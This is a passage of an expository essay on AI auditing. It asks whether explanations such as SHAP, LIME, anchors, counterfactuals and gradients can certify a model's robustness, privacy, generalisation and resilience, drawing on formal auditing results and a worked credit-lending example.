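# Whether explanations of AI systems can verify robustness, privacy, generalisation and resilience for an auditor

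## Audits, explanations and the four properties

An AI audit is a systematic assessment of an AI system against criteria fixed in advance. Auditors test the system, read its documentation and interview the people who built it. Sometimes the company that holds the model also gives them explanations of why the model produces its outputs, and offers these as evidence that the model is robust, protects personal data or will keep working when conditions change.

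Suppose a lender uses a model to predict which applicants will default on a loan, and an auditor asks for evidence that the model is sound. The lender sends a chart with eight bars, one for each input (income, loan amount, age, gender, race and so on). The longer the bar, the more that input moves the model's predictions. The lender says the chart shows that the model is sound.

*AI Verify Sample Report* (AI Verify Foundation, 2023) illustrates the output of a Singaporean toolkit for testing AI systems, using a made-up company and a mock credit-risk model. Its bar chart explains the model's predictions by its eight inputs, which account for 100% of them by the toolkit's calculation. In the report's robustness test, the toolkit alters the test data to push the model into different predictions, and accuracy drops from 50% to 26%. Nobody could have read that drop from the chart, even though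 the model is a logistic regression, about as simple as a credit model gets. The figures are mock, so they are not evidence about real lending. The chart does show that race and gender are among the inputs, which an auditor can ask the lender about.

What can an explanation establish about a property of a system, and can it ever be a certificate, meaning evidence that, once checked, guarantees the property under stated assumptions? These questions have to be answered separately for each property, because the claim that a system is "sound" is too vague to check.

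It has some practical importance, at least in finance. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed 118 firms for the Bank's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) and found that 75% already used AI. Of those users, 81% used some explanation method, and the two most popular methods both score inputs by their contribution to the predictions, as the lender's chart does. Of the firms using or planning to use AI, 46% said they only partly understood the technology, largely because they had bought models from someone else. A new edition of the survey ran until the end of July 2026, with results due by the end of the year, according to *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (2026), an update from the law firm Burges Salmon.

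### Who audits, and what they get to see

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) classifies auditors by their relationship to the organisation they audit. Internal auditors work for it, external auditors have a contract with it, and third-party auditors, such as regulators, journalists or non-profits, do neither. Several kinds of auditor can examine a bank's model, including supervisors. In the United States, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk in April 2026 with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (Federal Reserve, 2026). For judging what an explanation proves, an auditor's position outside the development team matters more than whether they have a contract. An auditor here is anyone outside that team who must reach a justified verdict on whether the system has a stated property. The provider is the organisation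 that holds the model and decides what to release.

At a minimum, an auditor can submit cases of her choosing and read the model's outputs. The provider may add explanations to the outputs, as the lender did, or grant access to the weights, which are the numbers inside the model set by training. With the weights, she can compute gradients, observe internal activations and retrain the model slightly to see what behaviour surfaces. Training data and logs record how the model was made and what it has done since, and an auditor can have them without the weights, or vice versa.

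Papers define black-, grey- and white-box access differently, so it is safer to list what the auditor holds than to rely on these labels. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) uses "black-box" for queries alone, "white-box" for full access to the model and "grey-box" for levels in between. It classes training data and documentation separately, as "outside-the-box". *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which concerns investigations after an incident, counts training data as white-box. It counts logs as grey-box because a business running someone else's model has the logs but not the weights.

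Researchers disagree about how much access an auditor needs, though less than it first seems. Cen and Alur argue for query access as the minimum. Queries test the system's own behaviour, don't require the provider to reveal trade secrets, and still work after the provider changes its training methods. They concede that queries cannot reveal a developer's intentions or whether it follows good practice. Casper and colleagues want more access because having the weights allows stronger tests. An auditor with the gradients can follow them towards an input that breaks the model, while an auditor with only queries must estimate them laboriously or search without them. They also point out that the provider need not hand over a copy of the weights. It can let auditors run computations on them through an interface, or work in a secure room on its premises.

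In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) grade audits of leading AI companies on four levels, according to how much the auditor has to take the company's word for. At the top level, the auditor can rule out significant deception. They do not think the top two levels are feasible yet, and they describe the lowest as the peak of current practice. A feature chart that the provider emails to the auditor would rank fairly low on such a scale.

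### The kinds of explanation

Take one applicant whom the lender's model has refused.

Computing a gradient map requires the model's weights. For the application being scored, the map gives one number per input, which measures how fast the model's score would change if that input changed by a tiny amount. Researchers mostly make these maps for images, where the result is a heat map that is bright at the pixels to which the score is most sensitive.

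LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) requires only queries to the model. It makes many altered copies of the application, runs them through the model and fits a small linear formula to the outputs, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily. For applicants much like this one, the formula might give income a weight of +0.4 and past defaults a weight of −0.3.

SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations) can also work from queries. It takes the application and a set of background cases, and assigns each input a score. The scores add up to the difference between the model's output for this applicant and its average output. If the average estimated chance of repayment is 0.60 and this applicant gets 0.35, the scores might be −0.20 for income, −0.10 for past defaults and +0.05 for home ownership. Each score reflects how much one input changes the output across the possible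 combinations of the others. The lender's chart pools such scores over all predictions, ignoring whether each is positive or negative.

An anchor is a rule that almost determines the model's decision. The method takes an application and query access to the model, and returns a rule such as "if the applicant has two or more past defaults and an income under £20,000, the model refuses". It also estimates how often the rule holds when everything else about the applicant varies, for example 95% of the time.

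A counterfactual explanation is another application that is close to the first but gets a different decision. For example, the model might reject an applicant but accept the same person with £3,000 more income. The closest counterfactual is the nearest such application under the chosen distance measure.

All of these explanations are post-hoc, meaning a separate method produces them after training, and local, meaning each explains the model's output for a single input.

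Some models need no separate explanation method because a person can read them directly. *Interpretability and Explainability* (Marcinkevičs and Vogt, 2020) describes falling rule lists, which apply if-then rules in order, with the estimated risk falling at each step, and scoring systems, which use few inputs and whole-number points. A credit scoring system might assign two points for each past default and one for a low income, and reject any application that reaches three. The scorecard that produces the decision also explains it, so the explanation is intrinsic. A simple type of formula does not guarantee that a person can read the model. The paper cites the researcher Zachary Lipton's point that a linear model with a great many inputs is no more readable than a compact neural network.

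Mechanistic explanations are for networks that nobody can read directly. A researcher studies the weights and internal activations, which takes a lot of time, and produces a description of the algorithm that the weights carry out. For a small network trained on clock arithmetic, where 9 + 5 = 2, the description might be that the network turns each number into an angle, adds the angles, and reads the answer from the resulting angle.

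### Robustness, generalisation, privacy, resilience

Robustness means that small changes to an input do not change the model's decision. The robustness radius measures this at a given input, as the largest distance the input can move in any direction without changing the decision.

Generalisation is a model's performance on data it did not train on. This data may come from the same distribution as the training data (next month's applicants in a stable economy) or from a shifted one (applicants in a recession).

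Privacy concerns what a model reveals about the people in its training data. A model may, for example, have memorised records that someone can later recover or recognise. Differential privacy, the best-known formal definition, requires a training procedure to guarantee that adding or removing one person's data changes the probability of any result by at most a fixed factor, plus a small allowance.

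Resilience is the ability of a deployed system to keep working, or to recover, after faults, attacks or changed conditions. For the lender, this covers the data feeds, the backup system and the staff who step in when the model goes wrong.

People often conflate these terms. For example, the AI Verify Foundation defines robustness partly as being "resilient against attacks". But robustness depends on the function from inputs to outputs, generalisation on that function and the data it is applied to, privacy on the training, and resilience on the whole system around the model. There is no obvious reason to expect one bar chart to provide evidence about all four.

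### Where the hope came from

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) made an influential early case for using explanations in this way. They point out that accuracy is easy to score, but safety and non-discrimination often aren't, because nobody can list every test a semi-autonomous car would have to pass, or every hidden factor that might make a credit-scoring system discriminate. They observe that a popular fallback is interpretability, because if the system can explain its reasoning, a person can check whether that reasoning is sound.

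Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that the need for explanation stems from incompleteness in how people have formalised the problem. Incompleteness differs from uncertainty, which engineers can quantify and include in their calculations, as with an estimate of a missile's position. They can't do that for a consideration that nobody wrote down. One example is a clinical system that optimises cholesterol control but ignores whether patients will stick to the treatment. A doctor who sees what the system relies on can notice that it leaves out adherence. Doshi-Velez and Kim see no need for explanation where the stakes are low or long use has validated a system, and they give postal-code sorting and aircraft collision avoidance as examples.

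This is convincing as an argument about finding faults, and there are cases to support it. Marcinkevičs and Vogt cite work by Rich Caruana and colleagues on predicting pneumonia risk, in which a readable model let the researchers see and then reduce unwanted confounding in the data.

Doshi-Velez and Kim claim only that interpretability "can assist in qualitatively ascertaining" whether a system meets aims such as privacy and robustness. An explanation can help the doctor notice a missing consideration. But a robustness radius or a privacy bound is a number, and she cannot tell from the explanation how far an input may move before the decision flips, or how much the training procedure could reveal about one patient.

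The second limit follows from their passing remark that researchers on privacy and fairness had already formalised their criteria, and that rigorous work had blossomed as a result, "without the need for interpretability". The argument from incompleteness is therefore weakest where the property an auditor has to verify is most exactly defined. Once somebody has written down a privacy bound or a robustness radius, the gap that the explanation was supposed to cover has closed, at least for that property. Where no exact definition exists, as with a lender's promise that its system will cope with whatever next year brings, an explanation may well help, but it has no precise claim to certify.

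Later statements of this hope tend to omit the adverb. Marcinkevičs and Vogt list privacy among the goals of the field and write that explanations can help people understand whether a system preserves it, but they give no example. BIS's *Project Noor* (2025) describes a prototype that the Bank for International Settlements is still building with the Hong Kong and British financial regulators. Supervisors are meant to use it to "verify model transparency, assess fairness, and test robustness" by combining explanation methods with risk analytics. Its sponsors do not intend it to set standards. Supervisors have reason to want such a tool. BIS's *Managing explanations* (2025) warns that complex models whose outputs people struggle to explain pose significant problems for regulators and firms.

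A better argument, which doesn't rest on incompleteness, is that a definition specifies what an auditor should check but not how, and knowledge of a model's internals might supply the method. Casper and colleagues make roughly this case for mechanistic explanations. A finite number of queries can expose failures but cannot, without further assumptions, guarantee that there are none. Someone who thoroughly understood the model's computation could predict its behaviour over whole classes of inputs, and so would have evidence against failures on untested inputs. But the thorough analyses that Casper and colleagues could cite in 2024 were of networks doing simple tasks, and they called scaling them up an open challenge.

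## What counts as verifying a property

The evidence from an audit limits what the auditor can honestly conclude. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) allows accountants two kinds of conclusion in *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), its standard for assurance work on anything other than past accounts. After thorough work ("reasonable assurance"), the accountant can give an opinion on whether a claim meets the criteria. After lighter work ("limited assurance"), she can report only whether anything came to her attention that makes her believe the claim is materially wrong.

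Brundage and colleagues' sample conclusion for the lowest of their four audit levels is that three weeks of testing through an API found no evidence that a system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. This describes only what the testing found, so readers have to guess how much it implies about the system.

### Finding faults, bounding them, ruling them out

Suppose the auditor of the lender's credit model finds two applications that differ only in gender and get different decisions. This diagnostic evidence proves that the fault exists. If she searches and finds no such pair, she can report little more than the search itself. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra made the same point about software, writing that testing can be used "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their ...". Sebastian Szyller applies it to attacks in *Pinky Promise or Ironclad?* (2026), a talk on guarantees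 in machine learning. Attacking a system is a good way to catch coding errors and bad assumptions, but a failed attack puts no bound on how well other attacks could do. To treat it as proof of security, the auditor has to assume that no present or future attacker is better than she is.

An auditor can conclude more from statistical evidence. If she draws cases at random by a known rule and finds no failures, she can conclude that failures are rare among cases drawn by that rule, and state how likely her test was to miss a higher failure rate. She can't conclude that there are no failures, or that they are rare among cases drawn differently. For example, a fault that affects one in a thousand artificial applications might affect a third of applicants at a particular branch.

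A certificate rules out the fault under stated assumptions, and testing can occasionally produce one. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* explains that Dijkstra allowed for this when a function has finitely many inputs, because someone can try them all. A scorecard with three yes-or-no questions has only eight possible combinations of answers, so eight queries show every decision it can make, but a scorecard with thirty such questions would need over a billion.

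Engineers use the word "certificate" differently. Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021), in *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?*, define certification as a procedure by which a third party gives written assurance that something meets specified requirements. They reviewed 217 papers and concluded that no such procedure yet existed for machine-learning software. Such an assurance could rest on diagnostic evidence alone, which would make it a certificate in the engineers' sense but not in the sense used here.

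### A formal audit

*XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) gave one of the first precise accounts of how explanations fit into auditing. It defines an audit mathematically and counts how many fewer questions an auditor needs to ask if each answer comes with an explanation.

In Yadav and colleagues' setup, the provider holds a hidden model h. The auditor knows the model's type (such as linear or decision tree) but not its details. She sends the provider an input, and the provider returns the model's decision and an explanation of an agreed kind. She then either sends another input or stops and answers Yes or No. They assume that the provider tells the truth.

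The auditor wants to know whether a model h has some property, which a score function s measures on a scale from 0 (absent) to 1. The property studied is feature sensitivity, meaning whether changing one chosen input feature, and nothing else, ever changes the decision. An auditor might check whether a lung cancer detector is sensitive to pen markings on X-rays, or whether a lending model is sensitive to postcodes, which could stand in for race. A pair of inputs that differ only in the chosen feature is responsive if the model gives them different decisions, and s(h) is the probability that a pair drawn at random from all such pairs is responsive.

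An (ε, δ)-auditor then has to meet two conditions for every model of the given type:

- if s(h) > ε, she answers Yes with probability at least 1 − δ;
- if s(h) = 0, she always answers No.

Yes means that the feature matters, so it is the bad result when an auditor checks a lender's model for gender. An auditor who meets the conditions never says Yes about a model that ignores the feature, so a Yes is conclusive. A No is weaker because the feature may have no effect, it may affect a share of pairs no larger than ε, for which the definition allows either answer, or it may affect a larger share that the auditor missed, which happens with probability at most δ.

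The definition only makes sense for what Yadav and colleagues call a testable property. A property is testable if any two models h₁ and h₂ that give the same output on every input also have the same score, s(h₁) = s(h₂). Feature sensitivity is testable because a pair of inputs that gets two different decisions from one model gets the same two decisions from any model with identical outputs. If a property is not testable, two models could agree on every query while only one of them has the property, and the auditor could not tell by querying which one she had.

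### Auditing by random testing

The simplest audit uses no explanations. The auditor draws pairs at random, submits both members of each, and answers Yes as soon as a pair gets two different decisions.

If changing gender alone changes the decision for 1% of pairs, a random pair fails to reveal this with probability 0.99, and n independent pairs all fail with probability 0.99ⁿ. This first drops below 5% at n = 299, so the auditor needs 299 pairs, or 598 queries, to have a 95% chance of catching the lender. In general, the auditor needs O((1/ε) log(1/δ)) pairs, where ε is the fraction of pairs affected and δ is the accepted chance of missing the effect. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99% increases the number only to 459 pairs, but if gender matters for just one pair in a thousand, 95% confidence takes 2,995.

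If the auditor tests 299 random pairs and finds no effect, she can report that her test would have had at least a 95% chance of exposing an effect on more than 1% of pairs. The probability that the effect is smaller than that also depends on how plausible such an effect was before the test, so she can't put it at 95% from this result alone. No finite number of random pairs can establish that there is no effect at all. An advantage of random testing is that it works on any type of model.

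### What explanations save

Explanations can do much better, or no better at all, depending on the kind. These are the worst-case results:

| What the auditor receives | Type of model | Number of queries |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions on random pairs | Any | O((1/ε) log(1/δ)) |
| Decisions on chosen inputs | Linear, d features | O(d log(1/ε)) |
| Closest counterfactuals | Linear, d features | 1 |
| Anchors | Linear, d features | O(d log(2C/ε)), where C depends on d |
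| Decision paths | Decision tree, V nodes | O(V) |

Suppose an auditor makes a single query to a model that accepts an applicant with inputs a and b when 3a + 4b − 5 is positive, and otherwise rejects them. The auditor asks about the point (3, 2), where the formula gives 9 + 8 − 5 = 12, so the model accepts. The decision boundary is the line 3a + 4b = 5, and the shortest path to it is perpendicular to the line, along the direction of the weights (3, 4). Subtracting (3, 4) from the inputs lowers the formula's value by 3² + 4² = 25, so lowering it from 12 to zero requires subtracting 12/25 = 0.48 times the weights. The closest boundary point is therefore (3 − 1.44, 2 − 1.92) = (1.56, 0.08), and the closest counterfactual lies just beyond it.

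The auditor doesn't know these weights. She sees only the point she sent and the one that came back, and the difference between them is (1.44, 1.92), which is parallel to (3, 4). Neither component is zero, so both inputs matter. If the model ignored b, the shortest path to the boundary would run along the a axis, and the second component would be zero. Under the assumptions, this one answer therefore certifies with δ = 0 that both inputs matter, even if an input's effect is too rare for random testing to find in a reasonable time.

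One answer is enough to certify the property in the example because it reveals the model. Yadav and colleagues also describe a general strategy in which the auditor keeps track of every model that could have produced the answers so far, picks the question that will eliminate the most candidates however the provider replies, and stops once all the remaining candidates would get the same verdict. In the example, any line in the plane was a candidate at the start. After one counterfactual, only the line through (1.56, 0.08) at right angles to (1.44, 1.92) is left, and that is the model's boundary. A provider that wants to keep its model secret may object to this, and Yadav and colleagues suggest cryptography as a way round the problem.

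The certificate depends heavily on the auditor knowing that the model is linear. Add a third input, c, for the applicant's gender, coded 0 or 1. Suppose the model applies the same formula to everyone with a up to 10, but above that rejects all applicants with c = 1. The closest counterfactual to (3, 2) is still (1.56, 0.08) with c unchanged, because the ordinary boundary is 2.4 units away and the discriminatory region is 7 units away. This explanation is true, but an auditor who assumed the model was linear would see no change in c and wrongly conclude that the model ignores gender.

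The provider's honesty matters just as much. Yadav and colleagues write that if the provider answers every question from a different model, the auditor cannot detect this. They write that the remedy has to be procedural, such as giving the real model to a trusted third party who answers in the provider's place.

In the worst case, a truthful anchor can be useless to an auditor. For a linear model whose boundary passes through the origin, every point on the ray from the origin through the applicant gets the same decision as the applicant. A provider can truthfully return that ray as its anchor, and the auditor learns nothing beyond the decision itself. Typical anchors are more helpful. In an experiment on census income data, an auditor with ordinary box-shaped anchors needed fewer than half as many queries to estimate the model equally well. But the provider produces the anchors, so an auditor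 who wants a guarantee can't assume they will be typical.

For decision trees, the explanation is the path of tests that led to the decision. The auditor looks for the feature on that path and, if it isn't there, changes the input to follow a different branch. In the experiments, on a credit-default dataset with a tree of 1,030 nodes, she needed 54 queries on average to detect that the model used the applicant's sex, compared with 905 for random testing. On the census data, with a tree of 1,158 nodes, she needed 10 queries, compared with 160 for random testing.

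Every tree in the experiment used the feature, so these averages measure only how quickly an auditor detects that use. To establish that a tree never uses the feature, she has to see every path, and a tree has about half as many paths as nodes. Decision paths therefore speed up finding a fault far more than ruling one out.

The tree result also has a gap. Yadav and colleagues count a feature as sensitive if it appears on a path, but a tree can test for sex at a node and then reach the same decision on both branches, so that the feature never changes an outcome. The proof works for trees in which removing any test would change some decision, and trees trained in the usual way do not always meet that condition.

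### Which properties a model's outputs can settle

The four properties of the lender's system depend on different things, and testability shows which of them the model's outputs can settle.

A property is testable if a model's outputs determine whether the model has it. Robustness is testable, because two models with identical outputs have the same robustness radius at every input. It can still be hard to test, because there may be infinitely many outputs to check.

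Generalisation can be tested only against particular data. For a fixed set of next year's applicants, and a fixed record of whether each would repay, two models with identical outputs will have identical accuracy. But the auditor doesn't have next year's data, and the provider's explanation of the model doesn't supply it, however detailed the explanation is.

Differential privacy is not testable, because a training procedure with the guarantee and one without it can produce exactly the same model. Yadav and colleagues therefore exclude privacy and data deletion from their framework, since they regard both as properties of the learning algorithm rather than the model. Data deletion here means whether a provider has removed someone's records.

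Resilience is not testable either, because two lenders could run the same model inside very different systems. Brundage and colleagues use the term "configuration drift" for when a system's behaviour changes while its model stays the same, because somebody has relaxed a filter, connected a new tool or sent some users' requests to a different model. A correct audit of a lender's model could be out of date within a week if the lender changed the software around it.

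A perfect explanation of the function a model computes would cover robustness completely, generalisation partly, and privacy and resilience hardly at all. An explanation could in principle describe the training or the system instead, but auditors usually receive feature scores and counterfactuals, which describe the function.

### The argument for verification by explanation

When the lender sends its bar chart as proof that the model is sound, it relies on an argument that it doesn't spell out. The argument needs four premises:

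1. Faithfulness: the explanation matches what the model computes.
2. Sufficiency: if the explanation is faithful, it settles whether the system has the property.
3. Checkability: the auditor can confirm both of these herself.
4. Identity: the model that the provider explained is the model in use.

The auditor has verified the property if and only if all four conditions hold. She may still have learnt something useful if any of them fails.

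Post-hoc explanations of a model can be wrong, but they don't have to be. Leblanc (2023), in *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, lists among their flaws that they are "necessarily wrong", because they simplify the model. He quotes the argument that a completely faithful explanation would be the model itself, which would make the original redundant. He also gives examples of error, including a fast version of SHAP for tree models that can give a non-zero score to a feature with no influence on the prediction. This could mislead an auditor checking whether a model uses gender. But the point (1.56, 0.08) is an exact fact about the linear model above, and so is the path a tree took. These explanations are incomplete without being wrong, and how much they leave out is a question about sufficiency.

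An explanation is sufficient to verify a property only if there is some reason why explanations of its kind imply that property. In the linear case, the reason is that the closest counterfactual always lies in the direction of the weights. The tree that tests for sex without the test changing its output shows that this implication can fail even when the explanation is faithful. For the lender's chart, nobody has stated which bar lengths would imply which robustness radius, and it is hard to see how anyone could.

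Checking an explanation can take more queries than testing the property without one. Suppose the provider gives correct decisions, because the auditor already has some to compare, but might lie about the explanations. An anchor comes with an estimate of how often its rule holds, and the auditor can test that estimate by sampling. By the bound that Yadav and colleagues use, checking one anchor's estimate to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, takes about 18,400 samples. That is about thirty times the 598 queries that answered the original question at the 1% level without any explanation. They conclude that an auditor who suspects the provider of lying should ignore the anchors and test at random. Other explanations are no easier to check. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) shows that even basic consistency checks can take an impractically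 large number of queries when a model has many inputs.

Of the premises, identity has the most practical support. A provider could make decisions with one model and explain another, or change the model after the audit. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with cryptography. The provider first publishes a commitment, a string of characters that ties it to one set of weights without revealing them. With each explanation it then supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which lets the recipient confirm, without seeing the weights, that the provider ran an agreed version of LIME on them. For small neural networks, a proof took at most a minute and a half to produce and 0.12 seconds to check. This covers identity and one part of checkability, that the provider ran the agreed method. It doesn't show that LIME's linear formula describes the model well, so a provider can prove that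 it correctly computed an explanation that is misleading.

Another approach is to ask enough questions that every model consistent with the answers deserves the same verdict, so the verdict still holds if one such model replaces another. According to *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024), the only tractable algorithm for this requires the auditor to train many copies of the model, which is impractical if the model is large. Brundage and colleagues propose a more modest check from their second level upwards, in which auditors compare statistical signatures of the audited and deployed models. Even at the top level, they acknowledge that "no verification regime provides absolute guarantees".

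### Clarity or a guarantee

Leblanc thinks these problems also apply to models that people can read directly. He argues that interpretability in this sense "yields clarity, not a guarantee". His main example is fairness. Someone can read a model, see that race is not among its inputs, and still not know whether it is fair, because harmless-looking inputs may carry the same information in combination. To find out, they need statistics about the people the model is used to assess. He says the same of privacy, and adds that a readable model need not be robust or reliable either.

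The best reply is the single-query result, where an explanation gives a guarantee, with no probability of error, about an exactly defined property. A readable model does at least as well. If race isn't on the scorecard, and the scorecard is the whole model, then changing only an applicant's race will never change the decision. Leblanc's example doesn't contradict this, because fairness in his sense depends on the population as well as the function. He is right that readable models can be fragile, but the auditor wants to know whether this particular model is fragile. If it is linear and she can read it, she can work that out with a line of arithmetic (the robustness radius of the example at (3, 2) is 2.4), which can give her a guarantee that a fragile model is fragile.

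This reply succeeds only for properties of the function, and only where someone has proved a theorem for inferring the property from the explanation. Both examples also involve models so simple that the explanation is the model or reveals it. Auditors mostly receive other kinds of explanation, typically feature scores for a model of unknown form, and Leblanc's phrase seems about right for those.

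## How much a local explanation tells about a model

Even if the lender's explanation is perfectly faithful and the auditor knows it, she still needs the sufficiency premise, that a faithful explanation is enough to determine whether the model has the property. The premise held in the one-query audit of a linear model only because the auditor already knew the model was linear.

An explanation can easily be faithful to a model without being informative. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) describe an "explanation" that only repeats the model's output. It depends on the model, concerns a particular applicant and contains no errors, but nobody learns anything from it. They therefore ask how far an explanation narrows down the possible models for someone who has already seen the output.

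### The models that remain

Their definition starts from what the auditor already knows. She knows that the lender's model f belongs to some class F of functions, such as decision trees with at most three levels of tests, or all differentiable functions (roughly, those with no jumps or sharp corners). The lender reveals the model's output for an applicant x₀ and then adds an explanation, E(f, x₀). Each step eliminates candidates:

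- the prediction set contains every function g in F with g(x₀) = f(x₀);
- the explanation set contains every function g in the prediction set with E(g, x₀) = E(f, x₀).

An auditor can use an explanation to eliminate some candidates and still learn practically nothing new about the model. Suppose the candidates are trees with three levels and the explanation is the gradient. A tree's output changes only where an input crosses one of its thresholds, so the gradient is almost always zero. A zero gradient eliminates only the trees with a threshold at exactly one of the applicant's values, such as an income of £23,417.

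Günther and colleagues therefore call an explanation informative only if the explanation set is less complex than the prediction set. They measure this with Rademacher complexity, which is how well a class of functions can fit random noise. Each of n randomly drawn cases gets a label of +1 or −1 by coin toss. A function's score is the average of label times output over these cases, so a higher score means a closer match to the labels. The Rademacher complexity is the highest score in the class, averaged over all draws and tosses.

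With two applicants, there are four equally likely patterns of labels. If the class contains every function with outputs between −1 and 1, some function matches each pattern perfectly, and the complexity is 1. If the class contains only constant functions, it matches the two uniform patterns perfectly but scores 0 on the two mixed ones, so the complexity is (1 + 1 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.5. A class with a single function has complexity 0, because its good and bad matches cancel out. As the number of applicants, n, grows, the complexity of linear models with limited weights shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, while that of the class of all functions stays at 1. *Learning with Explanation Constraints* (2023) restates the 1/√n rate, which is a standard result.

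If both sets have a complexity of 1, the explanation does not rule out any pattern of decisions on any batch of new applicants.

### A spike next to the applicant

Suppose a lender's model has one input, income x in thousands of pounds. It gives each applicant a score of 0.02(x − 20) and accepts anyone with a positive score. An applicant on £30,000 scores 0.2, and the gradient there is 0.02 per £1,000. Their income would have to fall by £10,000 before the decision changed.

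Suppose a second model is identical except for a smooth-sided downward spike, £200 wide, that lowers the score by 1 at its centre, an income of £30,500. At £30,000 the two models have the same score and the same gradient, so the lender could truthfully send the same explanation for either. But the second model refuses this applicant after a pay rise of about £430, so its robustness radius is about £430, compared with £10,000 for the first model. The auditor cannot tell from the gradient which model she has.

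The proof that gradients are uninformative on differentiable functions uses the same construction in reverse. It starts with a batch of random applicants, labelled at random, and takes the function in the prediction set that best matches the labels. This function probably has the wrong gradient at x₀. With probability 1, none of the applicants is at x₀, so some small ball around x₀ contains none of them. Within a ball half as wide, the proof replaces the function with the lender's own model, and it joins the two smoothly in the gap. The repaired function has the right gradient at x₀, so it belongs to the explanation set, and its outputs on the batch are unchanged. The explanation set therefore fits the random labels as well as the prediction set does. This holds for every such batch and every set of labels, so the two complexities are equal.

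The gradient can add nothing even when an auditor already knows a lot about a model. For example, the auditor may know that the model's function stays within a tiny distance ε of some straight line. The function can still wiggle within that distance, and the gradient may reflect only a wiggle.

### What the auditor has to know first

The sides of the spike are nearly 800 times steeper than the rest of the model. An auditor who knows that the slope never exceeds 0.05 per £1,000 can rule the spike out. She can also use that limit and the score to guarantee a radius of 0.2/0.05, or £4,000, without an explanation.

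The gradient becomes useful once the auditor also has a limit on curvature, which is how fast the slope can change. Suppose the slope changes by at most 0.001 for each £1,000 of income. If income falls by d thousand pounds, the score is at least 0.2 − 0.02d − 0.0005d², which stays positive until d is about 8.28. This roughly doubles the guarantee, from £4,000 to about £8,280. Günther and colleagues prove that gradients are informative in general for functions with limits on both slope and curvature. A limit on slope alone is not enough, because the slope could jump to its maximum right beside the applicant.

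Their results for other explanations follow much the same pattern:

| Explanation | Not informative on | Informative on |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | All differentiable functions | Functions with limited slope and curvature |
| SHAP | Trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth |
| Anchor that holds in some but not all cases | Trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth |
| Anchor that always holds | – | Trees of any depth |
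| Some counterfactual, not necessarily the closest | Trees of any depth; all differentiable functions | Trees of limited depth; Lipschitz functions, if the auditor also gets the score at the counterfactual |
| Closest counterfactual | – | Trees of any depth; all differentiable functions |

A function is Lipschitz if its output never changes faster than some fixed rate. An auditor who knows this rate for a model and the model's score at a counterfactual knows its decision for every input close enough to that counterfactual.

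SHAP draws on the model's behaviour far from the applicant, but its scores depend only on the model's average output and its outputs for cases that share at least one exact value with the applicant, such as the same income to the penny. If the inputs vary continuously, a random batch of new applicants will contain no such cases. A deep enough tree can therefore give each new applicant a tiny region of their own, assign it any decision, and adjust its outputs elsewhere to restore the average, which leaves the original applicant's SHAP scores unchanged. A tree with three levels has at most eight regions, so it cannot do this for a large batch.

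An anchor that always holds and the closest counterfactual need no such background knowledge, because each describes a whole region in which the decision stays the same. But Günther and colleagues point out that counterfactual software searches for a nearby case with a different decision and does not guarantee that the case it finds is the closest.

A provider can also add to the explanation. Günther and colleagues propose that it state a gradient, a radius, and a limit on how fast the gradient changes within that radius. Such gradients are informative even if the auditor knows only that the model is differentiable with a limited slope. In the example, the lender would report a gradient of 0.02 and attest that within £10,000 of this income, the slope changes by at most 0.001 per £1,000. The auditor would calculate the same radius of £8,280 as before. If the lender falsely attested this about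 the model with the spike, she would still calculate £8,280, but the true radius would be £430.

An auditor can usually use a local explanation to draw conclusions about the model's behaviour elsewhere only if she knows that the model is smooth or simple, or trusts someone who says so. Günther and colleagues find it "hard to imagine" that current local explanations could be appropriate for auditing, regulation or high-risk uses, including under the EU's AI Act. Their theorems assume exact computation and do not depend on the provider being dishonest, so a developer debugging her own model faces the same limits.

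### Uninformative does not mean useless

That conclusion goes further than the theorems. Suppose the lender returns a counterfactual that differs from the applicant only in gender. If the auditor knows nothing about the model's form, the counterfactual counts as uninformative, because it fixes the decision for only one more case. A rich class of functions can fit that case and still fit noise just as well as before. Yet for diagnosis the counterfactual is the best evidence possible, because it proves that the model treats two otherwise identical people differently.

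Similarly, an anchor that holds 95% of the time is uninformative on trees of any depth, since the exceptions could fall on any batch of new applicants the auditor names. But if the 95% is accurate, the auditor can still conclude that exceptions make up only 5% of the cases the rule covers. Complexity depends on which patterns of decisions remain possible, not on how likely they are. These theorems therefore matter much more to an auditor who wants to rule out a fault than to one who wants to find a fault or estimate how common it is.

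The definition can also be too loose. Any reduction in complexity counts, however small, so a gradient counts as informative even when the functions' curvature limit is too high for an auditor to use the gradient. Günther and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet say how much information an explanation carries, or which curvature limits would make gradients useful in practice. They also set aside the question of what the information is about, and it may not be about the property under audit.

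### Feature scores and guessing

An auditor with a SHAP chart may only want to know whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower one applicant's estimated chance of repayment, or whether income matters near this applicant at all. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for a large family of methods, the scores may be no better than guessing even for these narrow questions.

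The family consists of methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on some baseline cases. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each input, each input gets the score it would have got alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients meet both conditions. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a straight path from a baseline input, such as an all-black image, to the input in question.

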